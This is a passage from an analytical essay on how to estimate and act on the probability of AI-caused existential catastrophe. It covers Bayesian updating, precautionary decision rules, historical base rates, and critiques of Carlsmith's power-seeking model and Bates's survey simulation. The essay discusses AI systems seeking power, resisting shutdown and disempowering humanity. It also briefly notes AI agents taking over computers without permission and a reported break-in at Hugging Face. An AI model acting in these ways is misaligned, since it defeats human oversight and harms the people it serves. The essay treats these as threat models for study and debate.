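Hickman's main illustration is two people who disagree about the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. One puts it at one in a million, and the other at 10%. Then a cyberattack that relies on AI shuts down the US power grid for a day. The doubter had given such an attack a 1% chance, and the worrier 80%. Hickman suggests that the doubter might raise their probability of catastrophe to one in a thousand, which she calls a tenfold increase, and the worrier to 10.2%.

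Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, lets us check these figures. Let *E* be the existential catastrophe and *C* the cyberattack:

*P*(*E* given *C*) = *P*(*C* given *E*) × *P*(*E*) / *P*(*C*)

The term *P*(*C* given *E*) is the chance of such an attack in a world that is heading for catastrophe. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the doubter's new estimate cannot exceed 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. A thousandfold increase, to one in a thousand, would require the attack to have a 1,000% chance of happening in such a world.

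A real tenfold increase would take the doubter to one in a hundred thousand, which is consistent if the doubter thinks the attack has a 10% chance in a world heading for catastrophe. Perhaps Hickman meant the doubter to start at one in ten thousand, since a tenfold rise from there ends at one in a thousand. The worrier's figures are consistent, and they imply an 81.6% chance of the attack if catastrophe is coming and 79.8% if it is not, so for the worrier the attack is hardly evidence of catastrophe.

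The copy of Hickman's post on the Effective Altruism Forum has the original figures without a correction. One reader there pointed out a repeated paragraph, but nobody mentioned the arithmetic. Hickman replied to that reader, promising more work on spelling out people's models of the world and adding, "I don't think point forecasts accomplish this very well."

The example still works after the correction. An event can multiply a person's estimate by at most one divided by the probability they had given the event, so the attack could raise the doubter's estimate by at most a hundredfold and the worrier's from 10% to at most 12.5%. If the attack never comes, the worrier, who expected it, should drop to 9.2%, while the doubter has almost nothing to revise. The error was detectable only because Hickman used numbers, since no calculation could have shown that a promise to become "much more concerned"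 was impossible to keep.

Consistency is only a modest virtue, however, because Bayes' rule limits how far people may move from their starting points but does not support the starting points themselves. Two people who agree about what each piece of evidence means will converge if enough of it arrives, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect very little to arrive. Hickman and her former colleagues published a method for finding useful evidence the same month. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts on AI risk to build simplified networks of linked forecasting questions, chosen for how much their answers would reveal about the larger question.

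### Acting without a reliable number

Aryeh Englander, commenting under the sceptics' essay at AI Snake Oil, accepted that the forecasts are unreliable but asked whether that uncertainty "cuts both ways". He wondered how Narayanan and Kapoor could be sure that restrictions would increase the risk, though he did not think that ignorance favoured restrictions either. They had proposed that governments adopt policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, and he asked whether those policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high.

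The sceptics' test is lopsided. A policy passes only if it would be worth having in a world with practically no risk of extinction, so the danger can never be the reason for adopting a policy, although it might help a government choose among policies that pass. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody knows how large the risk is, yet their test works as if it were close to zero.

A year before their essay, the philosopher Huw Price defended a nearly opposite test in response to a *Nature* editorial against talking about an AI doomsday. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, proposes that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Heather Douglas, emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting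 the innocent. In both, the burden of proof depends on which mistake is worse. Price concludes that people who want to set aside the risk of extinction have much more to prove than people who want to take it seriously.

His main case is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had failed in the cold. Six months earlier Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the seals' supplier, Thiokol, had warned his managers in a memo that such a failure could cost lives. The night before the launch he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol at first recommended a delay, but NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission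 of inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put it at about one in 100.

The engineers had no large statistical trials behind that estimate, and Price uses this to argue that AI differs from the Shuttle only in degree. The flight record could not have settled whether the estimate was right, because the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which would happen about 79% of the time even if the risk was one in 100 per flight. By the end of the programme NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were roughly right.

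But the Challenger engineers knew far more about the shuttle's seals than anyone knows about superintelligence, because they had designed the seals and examined used ones. Waiting for warmer weather would also have cost NASA very little, while a long halt to AI development would cost a great deal. People remember Boisjoly, one of those engineers, because he was right. To judge whether listening to alarms is a good rule, we would also need to count the false alarms.

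Price considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything if someone described a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades his victim to hand over a wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Price replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", but this relies on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. He also suggests trusting the expertise of the people who raise the alarm, but the sceptics deny that anybody has expertise in this question.

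### Chappell's argument from high stakes

Richard Chappell, another philosopher, tries to make the case with much smaller probabilities in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. His argument has four premises. First, humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it happens within five years. Second, the stakes are so high that we cannot be confident of surviving long afterwards. Third, even if progress is gradual, people could lose control of their future little by little. Fourth, we should not neglect credible near-term risks of disempowerment or extinction. He concludes that AI risk calls for urgent research and precautionary measures, but leaves open which measures.

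In Chappell's argument, the 1% is the chance that someone builds the technology, not the chance that it kills everyone. His second step requires only that people lack confidence in a good outcome. One commenter replied that the prior for any given decade should be far below 1%, that current methods were not leading to superintelligence, and that nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that does not exist. Chappell answered that giving something a 1% chance is very different from saying it will happen. He thought it incredible to deny that the present would rank among the hundred greatest periods of breakthrough in the history of computer science.

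In an earlier essay, *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell explains why people who are unsure should not settle near zero. Some ways of estimating the risk give high answers, and a modest person spreads their belief over all the methods, so the highest answers dominate the average. He considers anything from about 0.1% to 5% reasonable for the risk of an existential catastrophe from any cause this century, and admits that these are "basically made-up numbers". In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) argues that a model's very low estimate cannot reassure us much, because the model may be wrong. If a trusted model gives one in a million, but has a 1% chance of being mistaken, and the risk in that case is 1%, the overall risk is about one in ten thousand.

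The philosopher David Thorstad calls such reasoning the "nontrivial probability gambit". In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), he objects that anyone can name an unlikely future with enormous stakes. His example is a future in which everybody spends eternity tied up and listening to Christmas carols, which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He argues that most detailed claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another, so anyone who assigns 1% to one of them has to justify it. Chappell replied that people begin with different views of what is implausible, and that neither side can treat its own starting point as the default.

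Thorstad is mainly attacking claims about what humanity might achieve over millions of years. His objection is weaker against the first step of Chappell's argument about AI, because several companies are spending heavily on building superintelligence, while nobody is working on the eternal carols. It is stronger against the second step, where Chappell has to show that doubt about our survival is reasonable, not just possible.

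### Three rules for deciding with a range

Economists distinguish risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) applies this distinction to existential risk from AI. Decision theorists have developed rules for making decisions under uncertainty that need only a range of probabilities, or none at all.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalised one such rule, maxmin expected utility, in 1989. The decision-maker works out the expected result of each option at every probability in the range, and chooses the option whose worst expected result is best. A second approach is to look for a robust option, one that does tolerably well wherever in the range the true probability lies. One way to measure robustness is by regret, the amount by which an option falls short of the best available option at the same probability.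 The most robust option is the one whose largest regret is smallest. Under strict precaution, the decision-maker sets probabilities aside once a disaster is credible and chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome. Price's principle is milder, since it allows people to ignore a disaster that is improbable enough.

Suppose a government believes that the chance of advanced AI being dangerous lies between 0.1% and 10%. It can pass no new rules, introduce targeted safeguards, require a licence for powerful models, or ban them. Targeted safeguards might include regulating laboratories that synthesise viruses and disconnecting power plants from the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of measure, according to Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*. The costs below are imaginary, in arbitrary units, and lower is better.

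| Policy | Cost if AI is safe | Cost if AI is dangerous | Expected cost at 0.1% | Expected cost at 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 100.0 | 57.0 |
| Targeted safeguards | 5 | 500 | 5.5 | 54.5 | 11.5 |
| Licensing | 20 | 250 | 20.2 | 43.0 | 19.2 |
| Ban | 60 | 100 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 59.0 |

The expected cost of licensing at a 10% risk is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 250 = 43. Every policy does worst at the top of the range, and licensing has the lowest cost there, so a government that follows maxmin expected utility introduces licensing. A government that wants robustness chooses targeted safeguards, because their largest regret is smaller than that of any other policy. They are 11.5 units worse than licensing if the risk is 10% and 4.5 units worse than doing nothing if it is 0.1%. A government that follows strict precaution chooses the ban, because its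 cost of 100 is the lowest in the column for dangerous AI. A government that trusted the 0.1% estimate would do nothing.

Hickman's question about the range matters because the choice of policy depends on it. If the government lowers the top from 10% to 1%, maxmin narrowly leads to targeted safeguards, and robustness leads to no new rules. If it raises the top to 25%, maxmin leads to the ban and robustness to licensing. Maxmin and robustness therefore let a government avoid picking one probability, but it still has to decide which estimates are too high to count. Precaution needs no range, but somebody must still decide that the danger is credible, and Thorstad's carols show why that decision cannot be automatic.

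### How the sceptics can answer

Narayanan and Kapoor argue, against the defenders of numbers, that a bad number misleads more than a vague word. In AI as Normal Technology, they describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. The fears are no better founded than before, but they now look like the result of a calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which they call "admirably blunt" even though they strongly disagree with it.

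Chappell argues in *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade offs* that people who decline to put a number on something in effect ignore it. A reader objected that this misdescribes the critics, who are often reacting to earlier attempts at precision that went wrong. An experiment could test which side is right about officials by giving one group a warning in words and another the same warning with a percentage, then comparing the quality of their decisions. Lina Khan's remark about her 15% is only an anecdote, and the officials in Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment handled figures of 60% and 75% reasonably well.

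Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust what happens once officials accept a probability and multiply it by the number of lives at stake. One per cent of eight billion lives is 80 million, which would seem to justify almost any measure, and some people also count people not yet born. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. The rules for uncertainty don't avoid the problem, because maxmin, robustness and precaution all lead to the ban if we multiply every figure in the column for dangerous AI by 100 to reflect a higher value on humanity's survival.

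The sceptics can reply to the case for precaution that it may rule out restricting the technology as well as developing it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle rule out every option, including inaction, because each carries some risk of disaster. Suppose a ban drives AI development into secret programmes with weaker safeguards, and this raises the loss under a ban from 100 to 1,200 if AI is dangerous. A government that follows strict precaution must then reject the ban and choose licensing. If licensing has a similar effect, the government must choose targeted safeguards instead. Someone who thinks AI could prevent a deadly pandemic can use the same rule to argue against slowing AI down.

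This is a serious reply, but it is no harder to name a way a ban could go wrong than a way AI could.

Malcolm Sharpe, another commenter on the essay, raised a problem for both camps. To choose a policy, a government has to know what the policy would change, and p(doom) doesn't contain that information. For asteroids, the obvious baseline is the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, because the companies that make the systems more powerful also work on making them do what their users want, as part of building a good product. Sharpe thought this made the probabilistic approach useless. That goes too far, since a government can compare licensing with targeted safeguards without knowing what would happen if nobody worked on safety. But it would need to estimate how much each policy reduces the danger, and most people who publish a p(doom) don't offer such an estimate.

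## Whether any past events can supply a base rate for AI catastrophe

AI has never come close to killing everyone, so a base rate for extinction by AI would have to come from similar events. Philip Tetlock thinks forecasters can usually find some. Narayanan and Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology, quote his example of Grexit, the prospect in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever done so, but Tetlock argued that a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency change. He defends the same approach for shocks such as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

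Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even those events are far less unique than extinction by AI. They describe a scale that runs from coin tosses through car accidents to geopolitics, with AI extinction far beyond. Because they treat uniqueness as a matter of degree, they have to show that a reference class is too remote to help, not just that it is imperfect. The comparison with Grexit supports them, because a forecaster can count both failed and successful negotiations. Most reference classes proposed for AI contain no human extinctions, and a count of zero does not yield a probability without some further rule.

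### Earlier technologies

The usual rule for such cases is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose every new technology has the same unknown chance *p* of causing extinction, and that at the outset we find all values of *p* from 0 to 1 equally plausible. After *n* technologies without an extinction, we weight each value by (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that it would have produced such a clean record. The average value of *p* is then:

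∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. *A toy model for technological existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the rule to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls blindly from an urn. The urn may contain a black ball, which represents a technology that kills everybody.

In their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 general-purpose technologies, which spread through a whole economy and make many other inventions possible. The list runs from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Since none of the 24 caused human extinction, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/26, or 3.8%, that the next one will. Without nanotechnology, which had hardly transformed anything by 2005, the probability is 1/25, or 4%.

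That correction is trivial, but other changes to the list are not. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey say these technologies differ from others only in degree, and they cite scholars who recognise just two or three since the industrial revolution. With three, the rule gives 20%. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*, wondered why the list included ships and the printing press but not the screw, which goes into almost every machine. With a hundred major inventions, the rule gives about 1%.

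The rule's estimate also depends heavily on its starting assumption. Before agriculture, the first technology, *n* is 0 and the rule gives a 50% chance of extinction. It also implies that humanity had only a 4% chance of surviving all 24 technologies, which hardly anyone believes. Statisticians often prefer a different starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values of *p* near 0 and 1 and lowers the estimate after 24 technologies to 2%. But surviving 24 technologies does not rule out high values of *p*. If each technology had carried a 17% risk, humanity would still have had about a 1% chance of surviving them all.

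The estimate also depends on what counts as a disaster. The three-masted sailing ship, which is on the list, carried European diseases to the Americas, where they killed perhaps a tenth of the world's population over the following century. If we count catastrophes of that size and attribute these deaths to the ship, the general form of Laplace's rule, (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for *s* disasters in *n* cases, gives 2/26, or 7.7%. If we attribute them to smallpox instead, the estimate stays at 3.8%.

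Benthall (2026) raises the same problem about AI in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. If someone uses an AI system to design a deadly virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and the relevant history is that of pandemics and biological weapons. Benthall grants that this does not cover Geoffrey Hinton's fear of AI that acts for itself and dominates people.

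The main reason to doubt the comparison with earlier technologies is the fear that AI could copy itself and make plans. Electricity and steam power were also new, spread widely and frightened some people, but neither could do these things. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt concludes that newness alone is no reason for alarm, since no past technology directly killed 1% of humanity within a decade. He looks instead for properties that a technology shares with the things that did kill on that scale. AI worries him because it can replicate, adapt quickly and coordinate, and may seek power, which makes it resemble both epidemics and organised groups of people.

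### Other species

The most alarming reference class is the fate of other animals since humans appeared. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023), an economist's survey of base rates for extinction caused by artificial general intelligence, reports that about half of the species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out soon after people arrived.

Freitas-Groff asks how many comparably intelligent species there have been. As far as he knows, the other great apes caused no extinctions, so he also divides the 50% by the eight living species of great ape, which gives 6%, or by about 450 species of primate, which gives 0.1%. All three figures come from the same fossils, and the choice among them depends on whether one expects superhuman AI to be like humans or like clever animals in general.

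Steinhardt explains that even good hunters seldom wipe out their prey, because when the prey becomes scarce the hunters starve and the prey recovers. Humans escaped this limit because they ate many kinds of food, so they could hunt one species to extinction and live on the others. AI does not need humans for food, but for now it depends on them to run its power stations and chip factories, so a system that killed everyone today would soon stop working. Advanced robots could remove that protection. Humans also have an advantage that the mammoths lacked, because they are designing the AI systems that might threaten them.

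The timing is also a problem, because the megafauna took thousands of years to disappear. To turn this into a ten-year risk, Freitas-Groff splits the weight equally between the assumption that AI would cause extinctions no faster than a biological species and the assumption that its speed would depend on how much computation it performs. The ten-year risk from the human cases is about zero on the first assumption and roughly a quarter of the total on the second, and fossil evidence can't settle which is right.

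The record is less frightening when it includes all vertebrates. According to *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*, about 543 vertebrate species have disappeared since 1900, or 1.8% of the 29,400 species in the study, compared with a natural rate of about 0.02% per century. Most vertebrate species have so far survived alongside us, though often in much smaller numbers, and a similar decline in humans would still count as an existential catastrophe.

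### Disasters and accidents

Steinhardt's other class consists of events that killed a large share of humanity. He found 85 that killed at least 0.1%: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. Eleven events since 1500 killed at least 1% within a decade, or about a 2% chance per year. Disasters that killed 10% were about ten times rarer, at 0.2% per year.

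This is a usable base rate for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity from any cause. A forecaster could start from 2% per decade and estimate how much AI might add by making wars or epidemics more likely. But the rate can't simply be extrapolated to extinction. Disasters that kill ten times the share of humanity happen about a tenth as often, so if the pattern continued all the way to 100%, humans would face an extinction risk of about 0.02% a year. At that rate, our species would have had less than a one in a hundred million billion chance of surviving its 200,000 years. The pattern must therefore break down somewhere between 10% and 100%.

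One likely reason no past catastrophe has caused human extinction is that survivors recover. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

Industrial accidents are even further from extinction. The 1975 failure of the Banqiao dam in China killed up to 240,000 people by the highest estimates, including deaths from the famine and disease that followed, or about 0.006% of the world's population. Accidents do resemble the AI case in their causes, such as the schedule pressure and overruled engineers behind the *Challenger* disaster. But a flood ends when the reservoir is empty, whereas an AI system pursuing a goal could respond to people's attempts to stop it. Freitas-Groff similarly argues that killing every human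 by accident is very difficult and that deliberate pursuit of a goal makes it easier.

### Humanity's own survival

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use our long survival to limit the risk from nature. They assume a constant extinction rate μ per year. The chance of surviving for *t* years is then:

*P*(survival) = *e*^(−μ*t*)

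*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction from natural causes were one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" treats higher rates as practically excluded. At one in 87,000, or about 0.1% per century, the chance would be one in ten, which makes higher rates unlikely.

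Only survivors can do this calculation, which could make the risk look lower than it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if the risk were high, most species that survived to develop science would have done so quickly. They would look back on a short history, whereas ours is long. In their simplest model, accounting for this bias at most doubles the limit. The bias becomes serious only if developing science takes a nearly fixed time, with almost no chance of early success. They find that implausible because some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before similar changes in Europe.

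The bound covers asteroids, volcanoes, natural diseases and hazards that nobody has identified, provided they have not grown worse over time, but not anything our ancestors never faced. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, and with *t* = 81 the same formula gives a one-in-ten limit of 2.8% annual risk, which excludes very little. For superintelligence *t* is zero, so the formula gives no limit.

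Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human-made extinction risks are probably larger than natural ones. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If only 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, the risk in 1962 would have been more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the annual natural risk. This calculation depends on Kennedy's guess and an illustrative 0.1%, so it is no more secure than the AI estimates. But it shows that a low natural rate is not a reason to feel reassured about new technology.

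### How much the choice matters

The table shows the counts so far, all for extinction. The first row comes from a passage by Scott Alexander, which the commentator Richard Hanania reproduces. Alexander imagines someone arguing that a more intelligent successor has replaced an earlier human-like species about a dozen times, and wiped it out every time. The claim is shaky, because a species that evolves into another was not killed by its successor, but some of the other counts are at least as strange.

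| Reference class | Cases counted | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like species with a cleverer successor | 12 out of 12 replaced | 93% per successor |
| Megafauna after humans arrived | Humans as the only newcomer | 50%, over millennia |
| Megafauna after humans arrived | Averaged over 450 primate species | 0.1%, over millennia |
| General-purpose technologies | 3 since the industrial revolution | 20% per technology |
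| General-purpose technologies | 24 since the start of farming | 3.8% per technology |
| Major inventions | 100 since the start of farming | 1% per invention |
| Vertebrate species | Losses since 1900 | 1.8% in about 120 years |
| Our own species | 2,000 centuries survived | 0.05% per century |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of nearly 2,000 and cover different periods. Alexander calls this exchange "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. He concludes that using base rates is no easier than any other way of thinking about AI.

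Freitas-Groff is more hopeful. His range for extinction by 2070 runs from one in 10,000 to one in six, but he thinks the exercise still shows which comparisons a high or low figure depends on. Evan Hubinger, for example, estimates a risk of more than 10% within a decade. Among Freitas-Groff's classes that contain actual extinctions, only the effect of humans on large animals comes near that, at up to 16.5% in ten years. Anyone who defends Hubinger's figure from history therefore has to argue that advanced AI would affect humans as humans affected large animals. No count of past events can settle whether it would, because that depends on what kind of thing AI will be.

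Averaging the classes does not solve the problem. Freitas-Groff's weighted arithmetic mean is about 4%, while his weighted geometric mean, which gives the highest values less influence, is about 0.03%. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly argue that a number that changes a hundredfold with the method of averaging should not decide a law. But they go too far in saying that the classes provide no information about losing control of AI. The animal cases, at least, are a reason to take the possibility seriously, even though they don't show how likely it is.

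### From small incidents to large ones

A more promising approach would use AI's own record instead of analogies. Statisticians often study rare disasters by plotting how frequency falls as severity rises, then extending the curve past the worst case observed, as insurers and asteroid researchers do. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, applied this method to terrorism. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest attack, and seemed to many people a freak event. Clauset and Woodard estimated that the chance of at least one attack that large in about four decades had been between 11% and 35%.

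Deaths from terrorist attacks roughly followed a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−*a*) for some fixed exponent *a*. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extended this curve to the whole human population and got a three in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years, but advises readers not to take that figure very seriously.

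The data include more than 13,000 recorded attacks, but they cover only about three orders of magnitude, from a few deaths to a few thousand. Extending the curve to eight billion deaths covers nearly seven more. A slight downward bend in the curve would reduce the estimate by a factor of a thousand or more. The exponent also varied between about 1.5 and 3 over the period. If two curves agree at 3,000 deaths but their exponents differ by 1.5, their estimates for eight billion deaths differ by a factor of (8 billion / 3,000)^1.5, or about four billion.

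AI has no record comparable to that. In 2023 Freitas-Groff tried the method on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found at most a few dozen incidents in which AI had killed people, or fewer than ten on a more reasonable count. He fitted several standard curves and extended each to eight billion deaths. The normal and lognormal curves gave an annual probability of essentially zero. The Pareto curve, a form of power law, gave a probability as high as one in 10,000. None passed a statistical test of fit, and he warns that the results are tenuous.

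By September 2026 the database had grown to more than 1,600 incidents, but the extra entries are of limited use for estimating a base rate. Many concern fraud, deepfakes or other harms that kill nobody. Its editors rely largely on news reports, so the total rises with press attention as well as with harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, but the break-in caused no deaths, so it would not appear on a curve of fatalities.

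Even a complete record would face titotal's main objection, that it describes current AI while people worry about future AI. Fatal incidents so far come from systems such as self-driving cars, whose mistakes kill a few people at a time. A curve fitted to them would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, just as a curve fitted in July 1945 to the deaths from every bomb ever dropped would have made Hiroshima look practically impossible. Extrapolation works for asteroids because the same physics governs small and large impacts. But companies replace their AI models several times a year and design each one to do things the last could not.

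Researchers could choose a better measure of severity than deaths, such as the number of computers that AI agents take over without permission, or how long the agents go undetected. Such incidents are becoming common enough to count, and a rising trend would be a useful warning. But researchers would still need a model of how such a system could kill people before they could use these incidents to estimate deaths.

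## What models of AI catastrophe can and cannot establish

The best-known model of AI catastrophe is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), which divides one route to disaster into six steps and gives each a probability. Carlsmith was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on global risks. In his scenario, developers build AI agents with goals nobody intended, the agents seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and humanity permanently loses control. His final figure is the probability of existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes other than extinction.

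The steps concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These are *advanced*, outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out *plans*, and they are *strategically aware*, meaning they understand what they could do with power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of the whole sequence. The last two columns show the effect of moving each of the first five figures by 15 percentage points.

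| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's figure | 15 points lower | 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 65% | 95% |
| 3. Systems that will not seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look worth deploying | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 80% |
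| 5. This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six steps** | **5.1%** | **1.0%** | **17.5%** |

### Six judgments multiplied together

The 5% follows arithmetically from the six inputs, but the inputs are judgments. Carlsmith based the 65% on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion. He found the third step especially hard to think about, and he wrote of the sixth, "I haven't thought about this one very much". Two careful people could easily differ by more than 15 points on judgments like these. Yet raising each of the first five inputs by 15 points gives a result 18 times as high as lowering each by 15 points.

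Carlsmith reported that putting low and high values into every step gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps would be enough to bring the total to 12%.

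Open Philanthropy also invited philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly four million. The model did not narrow their disagreement, because each man could express his existing view of AI in the probabilities he gave its steps.

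Splitting a prediction into steps can also bias the answer downward, because people are often reluctant to go above 90%, and ten steps at 90% multiply to only 35%. Carlsmith tried to check for this by rewriting his argument with three steps, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%, but he admitted that the check was weak because he had got used to thinking in terms of the original six.

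### Simulating the uncertainty

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Alex Bates argued that using a single number for each step hides how lopsided the uncertainty is. The paper borrows its method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when common estimates imply that there should be many. The 2018 paper showed that when several very uncertain factors are multiplied, the average number of civilisations can be large even though there is a good chance that there are none.

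Bates surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps, but they assumed that someone builds human-level AI, set no deadline, and separated loss of control from deliberate misuse. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates then ran a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Slightly over half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher.

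Most results are low because one unlikely step can make the whole chain unlikely. A simulated chain that includes a 10% step can total at most 10%, because no other step can exceed 100%. Bates summarised the 5,000 results using the geometric mean of their odds, where the odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). This means multiplying all the odds, taking the 5,000th root and converting the answer back into a probability, which gave the essay's headline figure of 1.6%.

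Many readers objected to that choice of average. Suppose you win a game if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but you don't know which. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and if the two are equally likely, you should bet as if it were 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9%, which would make you refuse good bets. A government choosing a policy is in the same position, so it needs the ordinary average, which was about 9.6% in Bates's simulation.

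The simulation could not have lowered the ordinary average, because when the computer picks each answer independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. The 9.6% is therefore practically what Bates would have got by multiplying the plain averages of the answers to each question. The 18.7% was higher because Bates averaged the answers as odds, which gives extra weight to answers near 100%. The simulation adds the shape of the distribution, which has many low results and a few very high ones.

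There is a good case for using the geometric mean to combine several people's forecasts of the same event, and it has done well on questions whose answers are now known. So the dispute is partly about what the survey measured. The geometric mean is defensible if the answers are noisy estimates of one underlying risk, but misleading if they describe different ways the world might be.

Picking each answer independently causes a larger problem. If one person gives 10% at all six steps and another gives 99%, their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation instead picks one of their answers at random for each step, the average falls to 2.6% and the median to about 0.1%, although neither person believes anything close to that. Real respondents are less extreme, but people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others. When Bates kept each respondent's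 answers together, the ordinary average rose from 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates accepts that the method handles correlated answers poorly.

### One chain or many

Both models also leave out some routes to disaster. Carlsmith described his figure as a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives described in his second step. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also excluded cases where people use AI to seize power for themselves.

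Bates points out that Carlsmith's chain treats the arrival of advanced AI as a single event. If ten developers each released a system with an independent 5% chance of causing catastrophe, the total risk would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Soares and others think humanity will survive only if several things all go right. If survival required five successes with a 65% chance each, its probability would be about 12%. Splitting the argument into more steps usually lowers the estimated risk in Carlsmith's chain, where one failed step is enough to prevent catastrophe, but raises it in Soares's version.

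Grossi examines a related model, in which AI destroys humanity only if four protections all fail: scientific barriers to very powerful AI, a ban on building it, AI goals that leave humanity alone, and people's ability to detect and switch off dangerous systems. Someone with no idea whether any of them would work might give each a 50% chance of failing and conclude that the risk is about 6%. Grossi argues that this person should estimate a higher risk because of how the protections depend on one another. Nobody can choose between these structures using data, since the catastrophe has not happened by any route.

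### When powerful AI arrives

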